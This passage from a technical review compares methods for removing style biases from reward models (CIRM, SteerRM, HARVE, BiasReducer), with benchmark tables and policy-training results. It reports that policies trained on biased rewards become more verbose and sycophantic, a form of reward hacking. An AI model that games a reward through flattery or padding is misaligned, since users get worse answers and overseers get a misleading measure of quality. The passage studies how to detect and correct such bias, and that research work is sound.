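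The best evidence that CIRM reduced any bias comes from labelling about 60,000 prompts for DPO. Among the pairs labelled with GRM that differed in length, the longer response was preferred in 54.9% before the intervention and 51.7% after it. For exclamation marks, the figure fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and for bold type it stayed at about 65%. With FsfairX, four of the five figures rose slightly. The researchers suggest that the search selected too few neurons in FsfairX.

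The loss of accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs remains unexplained. It was 1.1 points for GRM and 0.7 for FsfairX, or only about three pairs and two pairs, so it may be chance. The intervention still had the intended effect when Gemma 2 9B trained on GRM's labels. Gemma's answers averaged 7.8 paragraph breaks before training, 8.6 after training on the original labels, and 7.9 after training on the corrected ones.

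### Effects on trained policies

The researchers trained two policies on labels from each reward model. Each cell shows the result with the original labels, followed by the result with CIRM.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 37.5% → 41.9% | 47.5% → 50.1% | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.8% → 39.5% | 49.7% → 51.2% | 7.64 → 7.62 |
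| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 58.8% → 59.2% | 57.2% → 56.6% | 8.01 → 7.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.3% → 57.8% | 58.6% → 60.5% | 8.07 → 8.15 |

CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases and the ordinary win rate in three. A fixed length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate more, by 2.8 to 7.0 points, but lowered the ordinary win rate in all four. A developer who cares about both measures might therefore prefer CIRM.

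It is less clear why the policies improved. Both improved with FsfairX, even though its measured biases had hardly changed. Chance may explain part of the improvement, since an ordinary win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and results also vary between training runs.

To test whether all five attributes were needed, the researchers left out one at a time, using FsfairX and Llama 3 8B only.

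| Attributes corrected | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 7.64 |
| All five | 39.5% | 51.2% | 7.62 |
| All but length | 37.1% | 49.8% | 7.81 |
| All but paragraphs | 38.2% | 50.9% | 7.53 |
| All but shared words | 40.0% | 50.2% | 7.54 |
| All but exclamation marks | 37.1% | 50.2% | 7.56 |
| All but bold type | 38.4% | 50.1% | 7.29 |

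The full set had the best ordinary win rate and came second among the corrected versions on the other two measures, which the researchers take as support for correcting the biases together. However, leaving out the roughly 100 neurons for exclamation marks lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, more than the 1.7 points gained by correcting everything. The changes from the five omissions add up to a loss of 6.7 points, about four times the total gain. Either the corrections reinforce one another strongly or most of these differences are noise, and noise seems more likely because FsfairX's choices changed so little.

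### Suppressing formatting features

A neuron often responds to several things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B to find formatting features in six reward models built on it. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in both Markdown and plain text, picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, and set them to zero during scoring.

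Suppressing the bias signals had a much larger effect than CIRM. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard split and fell by 5.1 on the easy split, shrinking the gap between them from about 42 points to just under 30. Accuracy also fell by one point on the style-matched normal split, so the edit probably removed a little useful information too.

Most formatting features were in the network's first few layers, where CIRM also found most of its neurons. After an early edit, later layers can still pick up the same attribute from other signals, which may be one reason neither method removed the bias completely.

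Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because the subtraction shifts plain responses as much as formatted ones. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only as much of the bias direction as each response contains, and it left accuracy nearly intact.

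Features found in one reward model also worked in others, but sometimes too strongly. Applying Skywork's formatting features to the Tulu 3 reward model raised its hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues also reduced a politeness bias in the Skywork model, but they did not report suppressing politeness and formatting together.

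## Editing the final scoring layer

Most reward models compute the score in the reward head as r = w·h + b₀, where h is the network's representation of the response, so a developer can also correct a bias by changing only the weights w. This leaves each response's h unchanged and adds no time to scoring. HARVE and BiasReducer, two methods from 2026, both edit w for several attributes at once, but they treat attributes whose directions overlap differently.

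### Why the order of removal matters

Suppose that adding one unit of an attribute to a response moves h by c. The score then changes by w·c. The edit

w′ = w − (w·c / c·c) c

subtracts the part of w that lies along c. Now w′·c = 0, so moving h along c no longer changes the score, and moving it in any perpendicular direction changes the score as much as before.

Two attributes are harder to correct for than one because their directions are rarely perpendicular. In the earlier example, a unit of length moves h by (1, 0) and a unit of formatting moves it by (0.6, 0.8). If w is (0.5, 0.25), each attribute adds 0.5 points per unit.

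| Edit | w | Effect of length | Effect of formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.25) | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Remove length | (0, 0.25) | 0 | +0.20 |
| Remove length, then formatting | (−0.12, 0.09) | −0.12 | 0 |
| Remove both together | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the length bias also removes most of the formatting bias, because the two directions overlap. Removing the remaining 0.20 of formatting bias then moves w along the formatting direction, which has a length component of 0.6, so the score depends on length again, this time with a penalty of 0.12. Reversing the order leaves a penalty on formatting instead. Repeating both steps shrinks the error but never quite removes it.

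Joint removal first replaces the two directions with perpendicular ones that span the same plane, here (1, 0) and (0, 1), and then subtracts the part of w that lies in that plane. In this two-dimensional example, that removes all of w. A real w has thousands of dimensions, and the edit leaves the part outside the plane unchanged. But if quality lies partly in the plane, the edit removes that part too.

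In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues point out that applying one projection after another does not in general give a projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, avoids this problem because each direction it removes is perpendicular to the earlier ones. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) also warns that a sequence of raw projections can return to a direction already removed. Fein and colleagues used perpendicular probes for the same reason when they edited activations.

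### HARVE and its test set

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove several directions from w together. They also built a test set, RewardHackBench, of 1,203 pairs. Each pair has a good response and a flawed one, and the flaw follows one of 13 patterns:

- **False authority:** invented sources, heavy legal jargon, or extra citations that don't support the point.
- **Broken reasoning:** a missing part of a legal test, or a reversed burden of proof.
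- **Sycophancy and caution:** reasoning bent towards the user's preferred outcome, disclaimers in place of an answer, or the removal of appropriate hedges.
- **Off-topic answers:** a good answer to a neighbouring question or to an altered instruction.
- **Style over substance:** confident errors, subtle errors, or distractors that people designed by hand.

The first eight patterns cover law, policy and compliance and account for 784 pairs. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini introduced the flaws, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a preference for long or short answers does little to identify the good one. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

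Before editing, eight reward models picked the good response in 68 to 84% of the test pairs. Results for single patterns varied much more. When the flaw was the removal of hedges, the three-billion-parameter GRM model picked the good response only 21% of the time, which fits the preference for confidence that other researchers have found.

Some of these patterns are judgment errors, in which a model fails to detect that an answer is wrong, rather than biases in the sense used here. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. For example, a reward model that overlooks a missing element in a legal test may lack the relevant legal knowledge.

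HARVE has five steps:

1. Score 157 training pairs and choose the three or four legal patterns on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each pattern, keep only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed response higher.
3. Average the difference in h between the flawed and good responses, and rescale it to length 1.
4. Find perpendicular directions that span all of these averages, using singular value decomposition.
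5. Subtract α times the part of w that lies in their span.

With α = 1, the score no longer depends on h within that span. The researchers chose a larger α for every model, which reverses the span's original effect on the score. At α = 1.25, the model penalises each direction a quarter as strongly as it used to reward it. At α = 2.5, the value for RM-Mistral, the penalty is one and a half times the old reward.

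The next table shows how often each model chose the better response before and after the edit, in percent.

| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
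| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

Accuracy on the targeted patterns rose by 15 to 36 points, and by 24 on average. (The paper's text gives an average of 21.1, which doesn't match its table.) These gains are large given that each direction is based on only 3 to 20 pairs. Accuracy on the other patterns rose for five models and fell for three, although the text says it rose for all eight.

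On RM-Bench's hard split, the average gain was 5.3 points, and nearly half of it came from RM-Mistral. The researchers consulted RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this gain is not fully independent evidence.

Fine-tuning each reward model on the same 157 pairs, mixed with 785 ordinary ones, raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by only 7 points. But it raised accuracy on the other patterns by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 for HARVE. Part of that advantage may come from the fine-tuning data, which covered all eight legal patterns, whereas HARVE used only three or four.

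### Do the removed directions interact?

Liu and colleagues split each of HARVE's directions into a part shared with a general style direction and a remainder specific to the pattern. They estimated the style direction by comparing the longest quarter of good responses with the shortest. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the remainders raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

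They conclude that flawed responses win because several directions interact, but the score is linear in h, so the reward head itself cannot contain such an interaction. Combining edits can still raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, because accuracy changes only when a pair's ranking changes. If a flawed response leads by 1 point and each of two edits removes 0.6, neither edit changes the ranking alone, but together they do.

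The researchers did not test each pattern's direction separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a developer should remove several biases at once. They also did not train a policy with an edited reward model.

### BiasReducer, step by step

BiasReducer, which shares its lead author and two other authors with HARVE, starts from seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learns an edit for each from the Skywork preference data, then selects which edits to use on a new dataset.

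**Learning to read the attributes.** For each of about 54,000 training pairs, Liu and colleagues subtract the rejected response's h from the chosen one's. A small encoder turns this difference into a list of 128 to 256 numbers, keeps the half with the largest absolute values, and passes them to a decoder that reconstructs the difference. They reserve one position in the list, called a coordinate, for each attribute.

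Extra terms in the loss tie these coordinates to the features they are named for. One term uses natural differences between responses. For example, the length coordinate has to correlate with the difference in word count more strongly than any other coordinate does, and the other named coordinates should not correlate with that difference. Another term uses controlled rewrites, so that lengthening a response has to raise the length coordinate and shortening it has to lower it. The hedging coordinate is trained only on natural differences because there are no hedging rewrites. A further coordinate captures the changes common to all rewrites, such as the tidying that double rewriting was designed to cancel.

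**Finding the direction to edit.** Let zₐ be the coordinate for attribute a. The edit direction is its covariance with the representation across the training responses:

Cₐ = Cov(h, zₐ)

The edit then has the same form as before, with a strength λ:

w′ = w − λ (w·Cₐ / Cₐ·Cₐ) Cₐ

The covariance between the score and zₐ is w·Cₐ, so at λ = 1 the two are uncorrelated on the training data. The choice of direction matters a great deal. When the researchers used the decoder's direction for the same coordinate, a single edit gained at most 0.6 points on average on any of their three tests.

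*LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing a concept from representations, uses the same covariance condition but shows that an orthogonal projection is generally not the least disruptive way to meet it. A less disruptive edit accounts for how much h varies in each direction. BiasReducer does not account for this variation, so it probably changes the scores more than necessary.

The method tries twelve values of the edit strength λ, from 0.125 to 2, and selects the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. The change in the scores is proportional to λ, so this rule always selects the largest value that the accuracy limit allows. The correlation disappears at λ = 1, but the rule can select a larger value. If an edit lowers accuracy only slightly, λ can go as high as 2, which turns a positive correlation into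 an equally large negative one.

To select edits for a new dataset, the method uses the new responses and their original scores but no preference labels. It ranks the attributes by the size of the covariance between score and coordinate, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. The single-edit version applies the top attribute's edit, and the combined version applies up to four edits.

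On JudgeBiasBench, the combined version's selection included the most helpful edit in 30 of 35 cases. Picking four of the seven attributes at random would include it in 20 cases on average. Using 100 response pairs instead of the full dataset gave the same top attribute in 89% of trials.

### How BiasReducer combines edits

The appendix to BiasReducer describes a sequence of edits, not a joint projection:

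1. Apply the edit for the highest-ranked attribute to w.
2. Compute the next attribute's edit from the w that results.
3. Check the accuracy of the cumulative edit on the held-out preference pairs. If it has fallen by more than two points, try smaller strengths for the new edit.
4. If none is small enough, reduce the strongest earlier edit by one level and try again, at most twice. If that also fails, skip the attribute.
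5. Stop after four edits or when no attributes are left.

For Skywork's Qwen3 1.7B model on RM-Bench's hard split, this procedure set the strength at 0.875 for sycophancy, 0.5 each for formatting and length, and 0.25 for confidence. On a test built from Chatbot Arena votes, it set the strength at 1.5 for length and 1.0 for formatting.

The method includes no check for whether a later edit has restored part of an earlier bias. Measuring accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is a poor substitute, because a small length penalty can leave that accuracy unchanged.

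The covariance directions can also overlap more than the attributes do. Suppose that h contains length (L), formatting (F) and quality along three perpendicular axes. As in the earlier worked example, the reward is quality + 0.5L + 0.5F, and length and formatting have a correlation of 0.6. The covariance direction for length is then (1, 0.6, 0), because longer responses also tend to have more formatting, and the direction for formatting is (0.6, 1, 0). The cosine similarity of these two directions is 0.88.

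Editing along the length direction at full strength leaves

quality − 0.09L + 0.15F.

This one edit removes most of both biases, reducing the variance of the undeserved part from 0.80 to 0.014. Adding the formatting edit leaves −0.13L + 0.08F. This lowers the variance only to 0.011 and makes the length penalty larger. If length and formatting were uncorrelated, their directions would be perpendicular, and each edit would remove only its own bias. Combining edits should therefore help more when the attributes are less correlated.

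### Three tests in which the plainer response is right

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer on RM-Bench's hard split and two other datasets.

JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 biases in language models that evaluate text, and BiasReducer uses the seven that concern style: length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote pairs that people had labelled, removing the stylistic feature from the better response and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those where its choice matched the original human choice. This left 2,380 pairs in the seven sets.

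Their own measure is the share of correct choices that become wrong after rewriting. A Skywork V2 model and a reward model from another series, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, each chose correctly on about 83% of the original pairs. Yet rewriting reversed 11% of the Skywork model's correct choices and 23% of the other model's, averaged over all the biases that apply to reward models. Formatting was the Skywork model's largest style bias, reversing 20% of its correct choices.

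Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs of unedited responses from Chatbot Arena. In each pair, people preferred the shorter response, though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

The table gives average accuracy for five reward models before any correction, then the gain from each method in percentage points.

| Test | Original accuracy | Fine-tuning, RRM style | Fine-tuning on rewrites | Single edit | Combined edits |
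|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench hard split | 52.5% | +4.2 | +2.0 | +6.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | +4.8 | +4.2 | +15.7 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +4.6 | +3.5 | +6.0 | +6.9 |

Both versions of BiasReducer did better on average than either kind of fine-tuning, and both improved every reward model on every test. Fine-tuning still scored higher in some cases. On JudgeBiasBench, RRM-style fine-tuning, which pairs responses with prompts they weren't written for, brought GRM's 8B model to 78.4%, compared with 74.7% for the combined edits. It brought the Qwen3 1.7B model to 77.3%, compared with 76.0% for fine-tuning on rewrites and 75.6% for the combined edits.

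The comparison somewhat favours BiasReducer. RRM was designed for training a reward model from the start, but this comparison used it to fine-tune models that were already trained. BiasReducer also had access to the test responses, without their labels, and selected its edits separately for each of JudgeBiasBench's seven sets, whereas fine-tuning produced one model for all seven.

HARVE is not among the methods compared. Both papers tested RM-Mistral on RM-Bench's hard split, where its accuracy rose by 20.7 points with HARVE and 10.7 with BiasReducer's combined edits. HARVE's larger gain doesn't show that joint projection is better, because HARVE used a very large α chosen partly with that benchmark. For GRM's 3B model, accuracy rose by 3.6 points with HARVE and 5.2 with BiasReducer.

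### One good edit or several

A single edit achieved 74% of the combined gain on RM-Bench, 87% on Arena-StyleConflict and 88% on JudgeBiasBench. The next table breaks down the gains further. Its first row uses, on every test, the one attribute whose edit did best on the held-out preference pairs.

| Edits | RM-Bench hard split | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, same attribute on every test | +6.6 | +10.1 | +1.0 |
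| One, chosen for each test | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Up to two | +8.4 | +17.7 | +6.4 |
| Up to three | +7.7 | +18.5 | +6.5 |
| Up to four | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| Up to six | +8.4 | +17.4 | +7.1 |

On Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench, choosing the attribute for each test added 5 to 6 points, while combining up to four edits added only 1 to 2 more. On RM-Bench, choosing the attribute didn't help, and combining edits added about 2 points, nearly all from the second edit.

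The averages hide some large reversals. InternLM2 7B gained 16.3 points on Arena-StyleConflict with one edit, 7.1 with up to two, 13.8 with up to three and 18.9 with up to four. Later edits may have undone part of earlier ones, as in the two-dimensional example, or the procedure may have weakened the first edit to make room for the second. Measuring the reward's dependence on every attribute after each step would distinguish these explanations.

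A stronger single edit sometimes beat the combination. GRM's 8B model gained 22.8 points on RM-Bench and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict from one edit at λ = 1, compared with 13.0 and 11.1 from the combined edits. BiasReducer had rejected that strength because it exceeded the limit on lost accuracy, so the larger gains probably came with lower accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For GRM's 3B model, editing the fixed attribute in the table's first row also beat the combination on both tests. Combined edits are therefore a modest improvement on average, and a developer should compare them with a well-chosen single edit.

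### Leakage between attributes

Leakage, meaning how strongly a coordinate correlates with attributes other than its own, averaged about 0.08 with full training and 0.31 without the loss term for natural differences. The correlation between a coordinate and its own attribute was only moderate with full training, at 0.55, and was 0.17 without that term.

The edits can overlap even when the coordinates have low leakage. In the example with three axes, even if a coordinate measured length perfectly, its covariance direction would still include formatting. The paper doesn't report how much the edit directions overlap.

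The edits still worked fairly well without the natural-difference term, when the coordinates no longer matched their names. The combined gain fell from 8.3 to 7.1 points on RM-Bench and from 6.9 to 2.8 on JudgeBiasBench. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from reducing a general preference for elaborate style, whichever attribute the edit is named after, so a "sycophancy" edit may not mainly affect sycophancy.

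### Effects on trained policies

Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, one using RM-Mistral with its original weights and the other using it with the combined edits. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses to 100 new prompts, rating quality from 1 to 10 and marking responses that were sycophantic or needlessly verbose.

| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
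|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

With the original reward, both policies became more verbose. The edited reward prevented most of the increase in Qwen's verbosity and reduced Llama's below its starting level, without lowering quality. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a smaller spread of scores is unlikely to explain the difference.

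The sycophancy results are encouraging but rest on very few responses, with a drop from 8 to 4 for Qwen and from 11 to 3 for Llama. Using RM-Mistral as the reward model also favours the edits, because it gained twice as much from them on Arena-StyleConflict as any of the other four models.

These runs are among the few that track more than one bias in a policy after a joint correction. Claude also judged whether each response expressed unsupported confidence, the bias of most concern when answers get shorter, but the paper's tables do not include that result. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made the policy overconfident, so the missing result would help show whether these edits avoid replacing length bias with overconfidence.

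The researchers did not run GRPO with a single edit, but they compared the single edit with the combined edits in best-of-N selection. With 256 candidates per prompt, the single edit gave slightly higher quality for both policies (5.10 vs. 4.97 for Qwen, and 4.56 vs. 4.49 for Llama). The combined edits reduced verbosity further for Llama, from 66% to 62%, and made no difference for Qwen. The quality differences are small enough to be noise, so there is no clear evidence yet that a policy benefits from the additional edits.

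### When style and quality agree

In all three of BiasReducer's tests, the better response is plainer or has less of the feature being tested. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, regardless of the responses' content. An edit that replaced a preference for long answers with an equally strong preference for short ones would therefore appear highly successful.

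HARVE's legal pairs have a similar limitation. They control for length, but in the pairs about hedging, the worse response always has fewer hedges, so a model that rewarded every hedge would score perfectly on those pairs.

BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, since the longer response is better in many ordinary preference pairs. But the limit applies only to average accuracy. If style and quality agree in half of the held-out pairs, accuracy could fall by 20 points on those and rise by 16 on the others, and the edit would still pass because the average would fall by only 2 points.

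The covariance direction makes such a loss likely when longer answers really are better. Suppose that quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length in the example with three axes. The length direction becomes (1, 0.6, 0.3), and the full-strength edit changes the reward to about

0.77 quality − 0.26L + 0.05F.

The edited reward gives less weight to quality and penalises length, although its correlation with length is zero.

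Results on RM-Bench's other splits would show how large this problem is. Sun and colleagues reported these results for their edits to formatting features, revealing that the gain on the hard split came with a loss on the easy one. Neither HARVE nor BiasReducer reports the easy split. The original data behind Arena-StyleConflict could also supply a matching test of pairs in which people preferred the longer and more formatted response. A successful edit would raise accuracy on the existing pairs by much more than it lowered accuracy on the new ones.
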